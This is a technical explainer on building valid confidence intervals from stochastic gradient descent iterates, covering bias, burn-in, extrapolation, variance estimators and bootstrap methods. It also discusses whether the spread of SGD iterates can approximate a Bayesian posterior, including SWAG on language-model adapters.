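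## How can SGD iterates give valid confidence intervals?

A 95% confidence interval is a range, calculated from data, that contains the true parameter in 95% of repetitions of the experiment with fresh data. The scatter of SGD iterates around a minimum changes with the learning rate η even when the information in the data stays the same, so it does not directly measure this uncertainty. Valid intervals usually use the average of the iterates, whose covariance does not depend on η to leading order. The user then has to control the bias of the average and estimate its variance, often from a single run.

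### Two wrong intervals from the same run

Suppose SGD estimates the mean of a stream of numbers with variance 1 by minimising the squared loss (θ − z)²/2. It uses η = 0.1, one number per update and n = 10,000 updates. The last iterate has a standard deviation of 0.23 around the true mean, while the average of all the iterates has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as that of the ordinary sample mean. Someone who mistakes the scatter of the iterates for sampling error would report a margin of ±0.45 instead of ±0.02, and more data would not narrow it.

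Dividing the scatter by √n, as for independent measurements, gives 0.0023, less than a quarter of the true standard error. Successive iterates have a correlation of 0.9, so 10,000 of them give the mean only as precisely as nη/(2 − η) ≈ 526 independent draws. A nominal 95% interval computed from 0.0023 contains the true mean only 35% of the time.

In a one-pass run, the last iterate can also give a valid confidence interval, because its error has covariance close to (η/B)Σ. For linear regression, Sheshukova, Durmus and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Rate of Gaussian Approximation for Online Linear Regression Problems* that the normal approximation gives probabilities with an error of order √η. Wei and colleagues propose a recursive algorithm for computing intervals around quantile estimates made with a constant learning rate. But intervals around the last iterate are wide unless η is very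 small. In the example, lowering η to log(n)/n ≈ 0.0009 gives the last iterate a standard deviation of 0.021, still twice that of the average. At much lower rates, the starting point would still affect the result after 10,000 updates.

### Why averaging removes the learning rate

The sum of updates that eliminated the preconditioner from averaged iterates also eliminates the learning rate. For plain SGD on a quadratic loss, it gives the average error ē as

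ē = −H⁻¹ξ̄ + H⁻¹(e_0 − e_n)/(ηn),

where ξ̄ is the average of the n noise terms. Its covariance is C/(nB), so the first term has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/(nB), the sandwich covariance divided by the number of examples used. The learning rate appears only in the second term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A higher η makes each iterate noisier, but it also makes the correlation between iterates fade sooner, and the two effects cancel in the average. For a given amount of data, the batch size doesn't matter to leading order either.

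To first order, the averaged iterate has the same error as the ordinary large-sample estimator θ̂, which exactly minimises the average loss over the same nB examples. The gradient of that loss is zero at θ̂, and expanding it around θ* gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ξ̄, where ξ̄ is the average gradient at θ*. The averaged iterate and θ̂ therefore differ only by terms smaller than 1/√(nB).

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, C = H and the covariance is H⁻¹/(nB). Chewi points out that this equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest covariance an unbiased estimator can have, and that no estimator can improve on it in a local minimax sense. If the model is wrong, the interval still has a well-defined target, the minimiser θ* of the population loss, and the covariance keeps its sandwich form, as Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters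 in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

When the loss is not quadratic, the nonlinear part of the gradient adds a term of order |e_k|² to each update. With a learning rate proportional to k^(−a), this term averages about k^(−a). In Chewi's proof, its contribution to √n·ē is of order n^(1/2−a), which vanishes as n grows only if a > 1/2. The proof also requires a < 1, so that the relaxation time, which grows like k^a, becomes a negligible fraction of the run. Convergence is slow when a is close to 1/2. At a = 0.51, n^(−0.01) is still 0.87 after a million updates.

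### Bias at a constant learning rate

With a constant η, the nonlinear term never fades. In the stationary distribution the mean of the iterates stays the same from one update to the next, so the average gradient must be zero. In one dimension, expanding the gradient to second order gives

h·E[e] + ½L‴·E[e²] = 0,

where L‴ is the third derivative of the loss at the minimum. Inserting the small-step variance E[e²] = ησ²/(2hB) gives the stationary bias

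E[e] ≈ −ηL‴σ²/(4h²B).

In many dimensions, Keslin and Wu's formula becomes −(η/2B)H⁻¹∇³L(θ*)[Σ]. The bracket means multiplying each third derivative by the matching entry of Σ and summing the products.

With h = L‴ = σ² = B = 1 and η = 0.1, the bias is about −0.025. After n = 10,000 updates, the half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96/√n = 0.0196. This is smaller than the magnitude of the bias, so the interval contains θ* only about 29% of the time. After 40,000 updates, the half-width has halved but the bias has not changed, so coverage falls to about 0.1%.

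Lowering η reduces the bias but prolongs the influence of the starting point. Keslin and Wu show that, relative to the standard error, the bias scales as η√n and the starting point's contribution as 1/(η√n). Their product is constant, so no learning rate makes both negligible. In the example, a start at distance 1 from the minimum contributes roughly 1/(η√n) standard errors, and the bias contributes η√n/4. At η = 0.02, each is half a standard error. For a fixed amount of data, raising B has the same effect on both as lowering η.

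#### Burn-in with a smaller learning rate

Discarding the early iterates, called the burn-in, removes this trade-off because the starting point's influence on the remaining iterates falls exponentially with the length of the burn-in. Keslin and Wu prove that the average of the remaining iterates is then asymptotically normal around θ* with the sandwich covariance if η√n → 0 and ηn is at least log n. A learning rate of n^(−a) with a between 1/2 and 1 satisfies both conditions, with a burn-in of order log(n)/η updates.

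In the example, η = 0.004 makes the bias a tenth of a standard error at n = 10,000. The starting point would shift an average over the whole run by 2.5 standard errors, but a burn-in of 1,000 updates reduces the shift to about 0.05. Discarding those iterates widens the interval by about 5%. This burn-in is long enough because the curvature is 1. In a direction of curvature 0.01, the relaxation time at this learning rate is 25,000 updates, which is longer than the run.

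#### Richardson–Romberg extrapolation

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation combines two runs so that their leading biases cancel. Dieuleveut and colleagues developed it for constant-rate SGD. Since the leading bias is proportional to η, a run at 2η has twice the bias of a run at η, and the combination

2θ̄(η) − θ̄(2η)

removes it. Both runs should use the same examples in the same order. Their noise averages are then equal, and the combination has the same covariance as one run. Keslin and Wu point out that independent runs would multiply the covariance by five (4 from the first run and 1 from the second), which makes an interval 2.2 times as wide. Even with shared data, the method doubles the number of gradient computations, and the higher rate 2η must be stable.

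Their theorem requires η√n → ∞, which makes the starting point negligible without burn-in, and nη³ → 0, which removes the remaining bias. Learning rates of n^(−a) with a between 1/3 and 1/2 satisfy both conditions. In a finite run, the starting point may still matter because extrapolation multiplies its leading contribution by 2 − ½ = 1.5.

Keslin and Wu tested the cancellation on regularised logistic regression with heavy-tailed observation weights, using 12,000 simulations of 262,144 iterates each. At η = 1/128, extrapolation changed √n times the mean error by 0.22298, with a 95% margin of 0.00040. The predicted change was 0.22335. The runs started at the minimum, so they test whether extrapolation removes the bias, but not whether it removes the influence of the starting point.

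#### When a smaller rate does not fix the centre

These remedies assume a single minimum with positive curvature. Under the assumptions of their non-convex limit theorem alone, Yu and colleagues can bound the bias only by a constant that does not shrink with η. One loss that meets these assumptions, their example x² + 10 sin x, has minima near −1.3 and 3.8. If the chain visits both, its mean lies between them, and a narrow interval around that mean may contain neither. To show that the bias shrinks with η, they add assumptions about the local shape of the loss.

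### Estimating the width from a single run

Write S for the sandwich covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹. For batches of one, Singh, Shukla and Vats (2024), in *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference*, give the interval for parameter j as

θ̄_j ± 1.96 · √(Ŝ_jj/n),

where Ŝ is an estimate of S. (The intervals printed by Chen, Lee and colleagues leave out the division by n.) In general, n becomes the number of examples, nB.

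#### The plug-in estimator

The direct approach is to estimate H and C separately. At each update, the algorithm computes the Hessian of the current example's loss and the outer product of that loss's gradient with itself, and adds them to running averages Ĥ and Ĉ. At the end, Ĥ⁻¹ĈĤ⁻¹ estimates S. Chen, Lee and colleagues evaluate both matrices at the current iterate instead of the final average, so the algorithm doesn't have to store the data. For their proof, they also replace very small eigenvalues of Ĥ with a positive threshold, but they didn't need this step in their experiments.

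Their theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, gradient noise with finite fourth moments and a Hessian that varies smoothly. For learning rates proportional to k^(−a), the estimate's error is of order n^(−a/2). For constant learning rates, Keslin and Wu prove, without assuming finite fourth moments, that the estimate converges to S if η → 0 and ηn → ∞. At a fixed η, a small error remains. In the mean-estimation example, the average squared gradient is 1.053 instead of 1 because it includes the variance of the iterates, so the interval is 2.6% too wide.

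The main obstacle to using the method is the size of the d × d matrix it has to store and invert, even if the user wants only the d individual variances. With a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. The method also needs second derivatives, which many existing training programs do not compute.

#### Batch means

The batch-means method estimates S from the iterates alone. It divides them into K consecutive blocks after burn-in and averages each block. (These blocks have nothing to do with the mini-batches of size B.) If a block of b iterates is much longer than the relaxation time, its average has covariance close to S/b for batches of one, and different blocks are nearly independent. The estimate is therefore

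Ŝ = (1/K) Σ b_i (θ̄_i − θ̄)(θ̄_i − θ̄)ᵀ,

where θ̄_i is the average of block i and b_i is its length.

The relaxation time grows as the learning rate decreases, so Chen, Lee and colleagues make later blocks longer. Their error bound is of order n^(−(1−a)/4). Even when a is close to 1/2, the bound is about n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times for the plug-in estimator at the same a. They still report reasonably good coverage with n^0.2 to n^0.3 blocks when a is near 1/2, or 10 to 32 blocks for 100,000 updates.

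Zhu, Chen and Wu (2023) extended the method, again with growing blocks, so that the number of updates need not be known in advance. Singh and colleagues found that this version performs poorly in finite runs because the early blocks are short, their averages are visibly non-normal, and further training never improves them. Singh and colleagues instead use equal blocks whose length is a power of two. Once the run is long enough, the algorithm merges neighbouring blocks and doubles the length. Their bound has the same order, n^(−(1−a)/4), at the recommended length, so the gain is in finite runs.

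Equal blocks also make it easy to correct a systematic error. Neighbouring block averages have a positive correlation, which makes Ŝ too small and the intervals too narrow. At a constant learning rate, the relative shortfall in variance is roughly the relaxation time divided by the block length. In the mean-estimation example, blocks of 100 iterates give a variance about 9.5% too low, and blocks of 200 about 4.7%. Because doubling the length halves the shortfall,

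2Ŝ(2b) − Ŝ(b)

cancels most of it. Singh and colleagues call this the lugsail estimator. It needs no extra storage, since averaging adjacent blocks gives the longer ones.

They compared the methods on linear regression with 5 million examples and 1,000 simulated runs per setting, using a = 0.51. Under their rule, such a run ends with about 305 blocks of 16,384 iterates. The lugsail estimator had the best coverage and the smallest covariance error in all three designs with five parameters, and also did clearly better in regression with absolute-value loss and 20 parameters. However, the linear regression loss is quadratic and the absolute-value loss is symmetric around its minimum, so the average has no leading bias in either problem. The experiments therefore test whether the intervals have the right width, but barely test whether they are centred correctly.

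#### Intervals that cancel the unknown variance

An interval can be valid without a consistent estimate of S. If the run is divided into a fixed number K of equal blocks, the block averages behave like K independent normal draws with the same unknown variance, and Student's t distribution accounts for the uncertainty about that variance. With ten blocks, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26. Zhu and Dong (2019), in *On Constructing Confidence Region for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that a batch-means method of this kind, which cancels the unknown variance and keeps the number of blocks fixed as the run grows, gives asymptotically valid confidence regions from the output of unmodified SGD.

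Random scaling uses the running averages instead of blocks. Lee, Liao and colleagues (2022) introduced it for SGD in *Fast and robust online inference with stochastic gradient descent via random scaling*. Let θ̄_s be the average of the first s iterates. For each parameter j, the algorithm computes

R_j = (1/n²) Σ s²(θ̄_{s,j} − θ̄_{n,j})², summed over s = 1, …, n,

and reports θ̄_{n,j} ± 6.75 · √(R_j/n). Expanding the square turns R_j into a few running sums, so the algorithm does not have to store the path.

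The method works because the rescaled partial sums of the errors approach √S_jj times a Brownian motion W on [0, 1]. R_j then approaches S_jj times the integral of (W(t) − tW(1))². The unknown S_jj cancels in the ratio of the average's error to √R_j, leaving a known distribution whose 97.5% point is about 6.75. R_j remains random however long the run, so the interval is wider on average than it would be with S known. √R_j averages about 0.38√S_jj, which makes the average interval 30% wider.

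This argument needs a limit theorem for the whole path of partial sums, not just the final one. Keslin and Wu prove such theorems for constant-rate SGD with burn-in or extrapolation, so random scaling should also be valid there. More recently, *Online Statistical Inference of Constrained Stochastic Optimization via Random Scaling* (2025) extends the method to problems with constraints, and *Inference for Newton Methods with Accelerated Sketch-and-Project via Random Scaling* (2026) extends it to a family of Newton methods.

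#### The multiplier bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates the effect of fresh data by randomly reweighting the data at hand. In the version that Fang and colleagues proposed in 2018, M extra copies of SGD run alongside the original on the same examples. Each copy multiplies every gradient by its own random positive weight w, which has mean 1 and variance 1. To leading order, the average of a copy differs from the original average by

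−H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ (w_k − 1)ξ_k.

Given the data, this difference has covariance close to S/n with a batch size of one. The spread of the M copies around the original average therefore estimates the spread of the original average around θ*, without computing a Hessian or choosing a block length. Each example requires M + 1 gradients instead of one. With M = 200, the simulated estimate of a 2.5% tail probability has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

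*Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of the bootstrap probabilities. For learning rates proportional to k^(−a), the bound is of order n^(−(a−1/2)) up to logarithmic factors, which approaches n^(−1/2) as a approaches 1. It holds for all convex sets at once, so it covers intervals and ellipsoids. The proof requires strong convexity, bounded weights and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

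In their analysis, the normal distribution with the sandwich covariance is less accurate than the bootstrap. After n updates, the actual covariance of the average differs from S/n by a relative amount of order n^(−(1−a)). This limits the best guaranteed accuracy to n^(−1/4), at a = 3/4, and Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues prove that no better rate is possible for a ≥ 3/4. The bootstrap copies share the finite-run covariance and so avoid this error. At n = one million and a = 0.9, the covariance error term n^(−(1−a)) is 0.25, while the bootstrap term n^(−(a−1/2)) is 0.004. But the bootstrap bound also grows like d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. For 20 parameters this is a factor of about 90, so the bound guarantees little at this sample size.

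An earlier paper by Anastasiou, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu, *Normal Approximation for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Non-Asymptotic Rates of Martingale CLT*, bounds errors in the expected values of twice-differentiable functions of the average. A coverage probability is the expected value of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the interval, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

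At a constant learning rate, the copies may also help estimate the stationary bias. Because w² has mean 2, a copy has twice the gradient noise variance of the original run, and so about twice its bias. The copies are therefore shifted from the original average by about the original run's bias. In the example with a bias of −0.025, subtracting the mean shift of the copies would move the estimate up by 0.025. This is a leading-order calculation and is not part of the theorem, which covers decreasing rates.

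| Method | Extra computation per example | Memory for d separate intervals | Average width relative to known S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | one Hessian | of order d² | 1 |
| Batch means, K growing | almost none | at most of order Kd | 1 |
| Ten fixed blocks | almost none | of order 10d | 1.12 |
| Random scaling | a few running sums | a few times d | 1.30 |
| Bootstrap with M copies | M gradients | of order Md | 1 |

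The widths are large-sample values. In a short run, the plug-in and batch-means intervals can be too narrow for SGD, even if their average width would be right for an independent process, because correlation between blocks or an inaccurate Ĥ distorts the estimate.

#### Many parameters, or a choice made during the run

If the estimates of 20 parameters were independent, their separate 95% intervals would all be correct only 36% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guarantees at least 95% joint coverage by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02, but because it ignores correlations, it can make the intervals wider than necessary. Singh and colleagues use the whole matrix Ŝ to search between these two values for a multiplier that gives the required joint coverage. In their simulations, intervals based on the growing-block estimator reached good joint coverage only by becoming much larger.

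A similar problem arises when someone watches the interval during training and stops once it looks convincing. Keslin and Wu construct intervals that are valid at all times from a fraction τ of the run onward. Their multiplier is the 95th percentile of the maximum of |W(t)|/√t for t between τ and 1. For τ = 0.1 it is about 2.8, so allowing a stop at any time in the last nine tenths of the run makes the interval about 45% wider.

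### Repeated passes over a fixed dataset

All these intervals assume that every update uses fresh examples. If SGD samples repeatedly from a dataset of N examples, the average of n iterates is centered on the training minimum θ̂, apart from the stationary bias, and has covariance S/(nB). Its error relative to the population minimum θ* also includes the error of θ̂, which has covariance S/N. After sampling 100N examples, a standard 95% interval would be ten times too narrow and would contain θ* only about 16% of the time.

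Rescaling can recover the sampling error. Suppose the algorithm draws examples independently with replacement, and take the averages of blocks of b updates, with b much larger than the relaxation time. Their deviations from the overall average have covariance close to S/(bB). Multiplying each deviation by

√(bB/N)

gives covariance S/N. For the mean of N = 10,000 numbers, with B = 10, η = 0.1 and blocks of 100 updates, a block average has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The factor is 0.32, and the result is 0.01, as it should be. (The correlation between blocks makes it about 5% too low.) Blocks of 1,000 updates would need no rescaling, since each uses as many draws as the dataset has examples, much like a bootstrap sample.

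This calculation requires independent sampling. With the usual reshuffling, the noise terms in a complete epoch nearly cancel, so epoch averages hardly vary and the estimated sampling error would be close to zero. Rescaling the covariance of the last iterate doesn't work either, because it generally has a different shape from the sandwich covariance.

For a model of moderate size, it is simpler to estimate H and C over the stored dataset at the final average of the iterates and use Ĥ⁻¹ĈĤ⁻¹/N directly as the covariance. The number of passes then does not affect the width of the confidence intervals.

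### Deep networks

A confidence interval for a single weight of a deep network usually has no well-defined true value to contain. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameter vector but not the network's output. Training on a new dataset could therefore produce nearly the same function with completely different weights. In networks with ReLU units, the rescaling described earlier also leaves the loss constant along curves of weights, so H⁻¹ does not exist.

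The estimate of C can also fail. A network that fits every training example exactly has C = 0 at its minimum, so a sandwich estimate would give zero sampling error, even though training on another dataset would produce a different network. Overfitting without a perfect fit also makes the estimate too small.

The non-convex theorem of Yu and colleagues requires the loss to grow in a way that weight decay can ensure, but it also requires noise whose distribution includes a part with positive density. A finite training set gives only finitely many possible mini-batch gradients, so this second condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Even where it does apply, it gives an interval for the stationary mean of the weights, and a network with those average weights need not perform well.

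Even convex models need special treatment when they have many parameters. For sparse linear regression with more parameters than examples, Chen, Lee and colleagues explain that the averaged iterate is no longer normally distributed under the usual penalty. They use a different stochastic algorithm and correct each coefficient's bias, which requires estimating an approximate inverse of the input covariance matrix. Their method assumes that the regression is linear and most coefficients are zero.

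#### What can be inferred about predictions

Predictions are a better target because they do not change when hidden units are exchanged or rescaled. For a regular model with a prediction f(x; θ) whose gradient with respect to θ is g, a first-order expansion gives the sampling variance

gᵀSg/N.

Singh and colleagues used this formula for logistic regression on bank transactions with 200 features. They classified a transaction as positive only if the lower end of the interval for its probability exceeded the cutoff, which reduced the error rate on test data. This rule works like a higher cutoff for uncertain cases, so the lower error rate does not show that the intervals have the right coverage.

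In an overparameterised model, the formula can miss most of the uncertainty. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, SGD never moves the parameters in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. The prediction for an input in that direction therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, even though the data contain no information about the correct value. A nonlinear network can have similar directions, so the stability of its predictions late in training is not evidence that they are accurate.

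Other methods don't use the distribution of the weights. Retraining a network on many resampled datasets directly measures how much its predictions vary due to the data and the training randomness combined, but it takes many times the compute of a single training run. Retraining with only the random seed changed measures the variation due to training randomness alone. Neither method detects errors that all the networks share.

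Ordinary statistics on fresh test data are enough to estimate how well one finished network performs. An accuracy of 90% on 10,000 independent test examples has a 95% margin of about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of passes. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out examples to set the width of an interval around each prediction. If new examples come from the same source, the intervals contain the new outcomes at about the chosen rate, on average over inputs. These intervals describe the range of likely outcomes, not the sampling error of the network's weights.

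## Can the spread of the iterates stand in for a Bayesian posterior?

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about the parameters with a probability distribution, the posterior, which is based on the one dataset at hand, whereas a confidence interval refers to repeated datasets. Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation for large models, but constant-rate SGD produces a roughly normal cloud of parameter vectors as a by-product of training. In a regular model, this cloud can match the posterior if the user tunes SGD for that purpose. In a neural network, it can improve the predicted probabilities, but it misses much of the uncertainty.

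### The posterior and its normal approximation

The posterior density is proportional to the prior density, which expresses what was plausible before seeing the data, times the likelihood. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of n examples minus 1/n times the log of the prior density. A normal prior centred at zero then acts as weight decay, and the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nL(θ)). Expanding L to second order around its minimum θ* gives the normal approximation

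N(θ*, (nH)⁻¹),

known as the Laplace approximation. For regular models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies it as n grows.

Doubling the dataset halves the posterior variance but not the covariance of the iterates, (η/B)Σ, so the learning rate has to depend on the size of the dataset for the two to match.

### Choosing the learning rate

Mandt and colleagues proposed choosing η so that the stationary distribution q is as close as possible to the posterior p. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For two normal distributions in d dimensions with the same centre and covariances V and (nH)⁻¹, it is

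KL = ½[n tr(HV) − log det(nH) − log det V − d].

Substitute V = (η/B)Σ. The Lyapunov equation gives tr(HV) = (η/2B) tr C, and log det V equals d log(η/B) plus a constant. The part that depends on η is therefore

(nη/4B) tr C − (d/2) log(η/B).

The first term penalises a cloud that is too wide, and the second one that is too narrow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

η = 2Bd/(n tr C).

For n = 100,000, B = 100 and an average noise variance of 1 per parameter, the tuned learning rate is 0.002. At this rate, the average excess loss (η/4B) tr C equals d/(2n), the same as under the normal approximation to the posterior. The tuning therefore matches only the overall width of the posterior.

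### Why one learning rate cannot match the shape

If C = H, the iterates have the same variance in every direction. At the tuned learning rate, this variance is 1/(n·h̄), where h̄ is the average curvature. The posterior variance in direction i is 1/(n·h_i), which is larger where the curvature is low. For curvatures of 10 and 1, the iterates' standard deviation is 1.35 times the posterior's in the steep direction and 0.43 times in the flat one. With curvatures of 10,000 and 1, the ratio in the flat direction falls to about 1/70, so the spread of the iterates would greatly understate the uncertainty about the parameter combination that the data determine least.

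A single learning rate would be enough to match the posterior if the gradient noise were equally strong in all directions, because Σ would then be proportional to H⁻¹. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) therefore adds such noise to every step, with a learning rate small enough for the added noise to outweigh the gradient noise.

The alternative is to precondition the gradient. With C = H and the preconditioner H⁻¹, the small-step covariance is (η/2B)H⁻¹, which equals the posterior covariance at

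η = 2B/n.

The finite step size makes the spread of the iterates slightly wider than this formula predicts, while drawing distinct examples for each batch makes it slightly narrower. In the formula Liu and colleagues derive for this case, the two corrections cancel exactly at η = 2B/n.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* shows that the preconditioner (2B/n)C⁻¹ gives the posterior covariance for any invertible C. With this preconditioner and V = H⁻¹/n, the two sides of the preconditioned Lyapunov equation are equal. The paper uses KL divergence from the posterior to compare three versions of SGD with SGLD on two linear regressions (wine and protein) and a logistic regression (skin), with 3 to 11 features.

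| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| Diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| Full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |

The full preconditioner is clearly the best. The diagonal preconditioner, with entries 2B/(nC_ii), does worse than a single learning rate on the skin data, although the paper presents it as the optimal diagonal choice. The formula may not be optimal, because the proof assumes that VP⁻¹ is independent of the preconditioner P, which is not true in general.

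The protein values are too large to be explained by a mismatch in shape alone. In eight dimensions, a divergence of 1,000 would require curvatures that differ by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Slow relaxation may be the cause. At the tuned rate with C = H, a direction of curvature h relaxes in h̄/(2h) passes over the data, where h̄ is the average curvature. A direction with a thousandth of the average curvature therefore takes 500 passes.

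#### Batches must be independent

These formulas assume that the algorithm draws each batch independently. Ordinary training code instead reshuffles the data each epoch, so the noise in different batches is negatively correlated and cancels over the epoch. This matters at η = 2B/n because preconditioned SGD relaxes in half a pass through the data. The correlations reduce the average variance to about 43% of the posterior variance, and the standard deviation to about two thirds of the posterior's. The spread of the iterates would therefore understate the uncertainty even in an ideal model with the ideal preconditioner.

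### When the model is wrong

When the model is misspecified, the posterior covariance H⁻¹/n differs from the sandwich covariance of the estimate, H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n. In the earlier example of a normal model that understates the variance (H = 1, C = 4), the posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, while the standard deviation of the estimate is 2/√n. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the best-fitting parameter in only 67% of datasets.

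Tuned SGD can reproduce either covariance. With a single parameter, the learning rate alone decides which: in this example η = B/(2n) gives the posterior variance and η = 2B/n the sampling variance. With many parameters, the choice of preconditioner matters, as Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, explain. At η = 2B/n (they write the step as h/2, so their rate appears as 4b/n), the results are:

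| Preconditioner | Covariance of the iterates | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2/n)Σ | in general, neither |
| C⁻¹ | H⁻¹/n | posterior |
| H⁻¹ | H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n | sampling distribution of the estimate |

Adding normal noise to the version with H⁻¹ produces weighted sums of the two covariances. In their theorem, η/B shrinks like 1/n as the dataset size n grows, and the path of the iterates around the training minimum, magnified by √n, converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The theorem requires neither a convex loss nor a correct model.

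Negrea and colleagues tested the predictions on flight-delay data, using a Poisson regression with 25 parameters and 150,000 examples. The data contained far more zeros than a Poisson model allows, so C and H differed much in scale. Both preconditioned versions of SGD behaved as predicted, while SGD without a preconditioner diverged at comparable step sizes. With the preconditioner H⁻¹, theory predicts one effectively independent draw per pass over the data. In their three experiments, each such draw took 1.1 to 1.5 passes.

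They also correct a claim in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, which proposes averaging the iterates over each pass and treating every average as one posterior draw. If C = H, such an average has the posterior variance multiplied by

1 − (1 − e^(−a))/a,

where a = ηhn/B is the number of relaxation times in a pass. The 2017 paper treats the second term as a small correction, but with η/B of order 1/n, it is not small. At a = 2 the factor is only 0.57. Raising it to 0.95 takes a = 20, and doing so in the flattest direction without making the steepest one unstable requires more batches per pass than ten times the condition number.

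These samplers have limited practical value for a model with few parameters, because someone who can compute θ* and H can draw from N(θ*, (nH)⁻¹) directly. For a model with millions of parameters, a full preconditioner is too large to store, so the methods that people use on networks do not match the posterior exactly.

### SWAG: a normal distribution fitted to late iterates

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG, the best-known of these methods, in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They first checked the theory behind the tuned learning rate on image classifiers. For two architectures the formula gave rates of about 1 to 4, while engineers normally use 0.1 or less. The size of the excess loss, d/(2n), suggests why. If a network has ten times as many parameters as examples, the excess loss is 5, which is more than the loss from guessing at random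 among 100 classes (4.6), and no quadratic approximation around a good minimum can hold that far out. The Hessian of one trained network also had a smallest eigenvalue of −272 (the largest was 3,580), so the weights were not at a minimum with positive curvature.

SWAG therefore does not try to calculate the right rate. After ordinary training, it continues SGD at a fairly high constant learning rate and saves the weights, usually once per epoch. It computes their mean θ̄, the variance D of each weight, and a low-rank covariance matrix R from the last K snapshots, and then uses

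N(θ̄, ½(D + R)).

The factor ½ is there because D and R both contain the variances, but it also halves the covariances between weights. To make a prediction, SWAG draws about 30 weight vectors from this distribution and averages the resulting networks' predicted probabilities. SWAG stores K + 2 extra copies of the weights.

Maddox and colleagues evaluated the predictions by calibration and test loss. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. The test loss is the negative log-likelihood, which also rewards accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, one SWAG model had a loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. An ensemble of three SWAG models reached 0.618. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the network's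 outputs before the softmax by one constant fitted on held-out data, often came close. However, it was not effective when the test images came from a different dataset.

These results show that SWAG improves predictions, but they don't establish that it samples the posterior. The width of SWAG's distribution depends on η, B and how often it saves the weights, none of which is tied to 1/n. With reshuffled data, snapshots at the ends of epochs mainly capture slow changes in the weights. This may explain why Maddox and colleagues found larger variance in directions where the loss is wider, while Feng and Tu measured the opposite over ten epochs.

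The iterates may occupy fewer dimensions than the posterior. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a model in which the stationary distribution lies on a one-dimensional subspace while the posterior has positive density everywhere, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions. In a more familiar extreme case, the model fits the training data perfectly, and the iterates can stop moving even though many other weight vectors remain plausible.

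### Comparisons on language models

Recent evaluations mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model and trains small additional matrices. Uncertainty methods then need to cover only those matrices. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to LoRA on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured these test losses on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

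| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Ensemble of five SWAG models | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | – | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Five SWAG models together perform about as well as the Laplace approximation, whose results Onal and colleagues took from an earlier paper. A single SWAG model helps less consistently. Averaging the snapshots into one model raised accuracy but made the model overconfident, with a loss of 1.00 on OpenBookQA. Sampling around the average lowered the loss to 0.60 without clearly improving accuracy.

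The advantage did not carry over to very different questions. After training on OpenBookQA, the ordinary fine-tuned model had a loss of 1.40 on law questions, compared with 1.42 for the five SWAG models and 1.74 for the Laplace approximation. The ordinary model also had the lowest loss on computer-science questions, at 1.29, compared with 1.37 and 1.35 for the two Bayesian methods.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) tested SWAG on the smaller language model RoBERTa-large. SWAG cut the test loss from 0.652 to 0.390 in one comparison but raised it from 0.406 to 0.628 in another. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, it scored 0.145, against 0.149 for a Laplace approximation on a more compact adapter, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*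 (2026) compared SWAG on LoRA with its own method, which randomises the attention layers. The new method gave narrower prediction intervals in every paired run and better calibration on average, but its mean prediction was slightly less accurate. Such comparisons tend to favour the method a paper proposes.

Distribution shift also remains difficult for newer Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for one of them, C-LoRA, on Llama-3.1-8B. After the same training, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.5 percentage points on OpenBookQA, but 26 on chemistry questions and 30 on physics questions.

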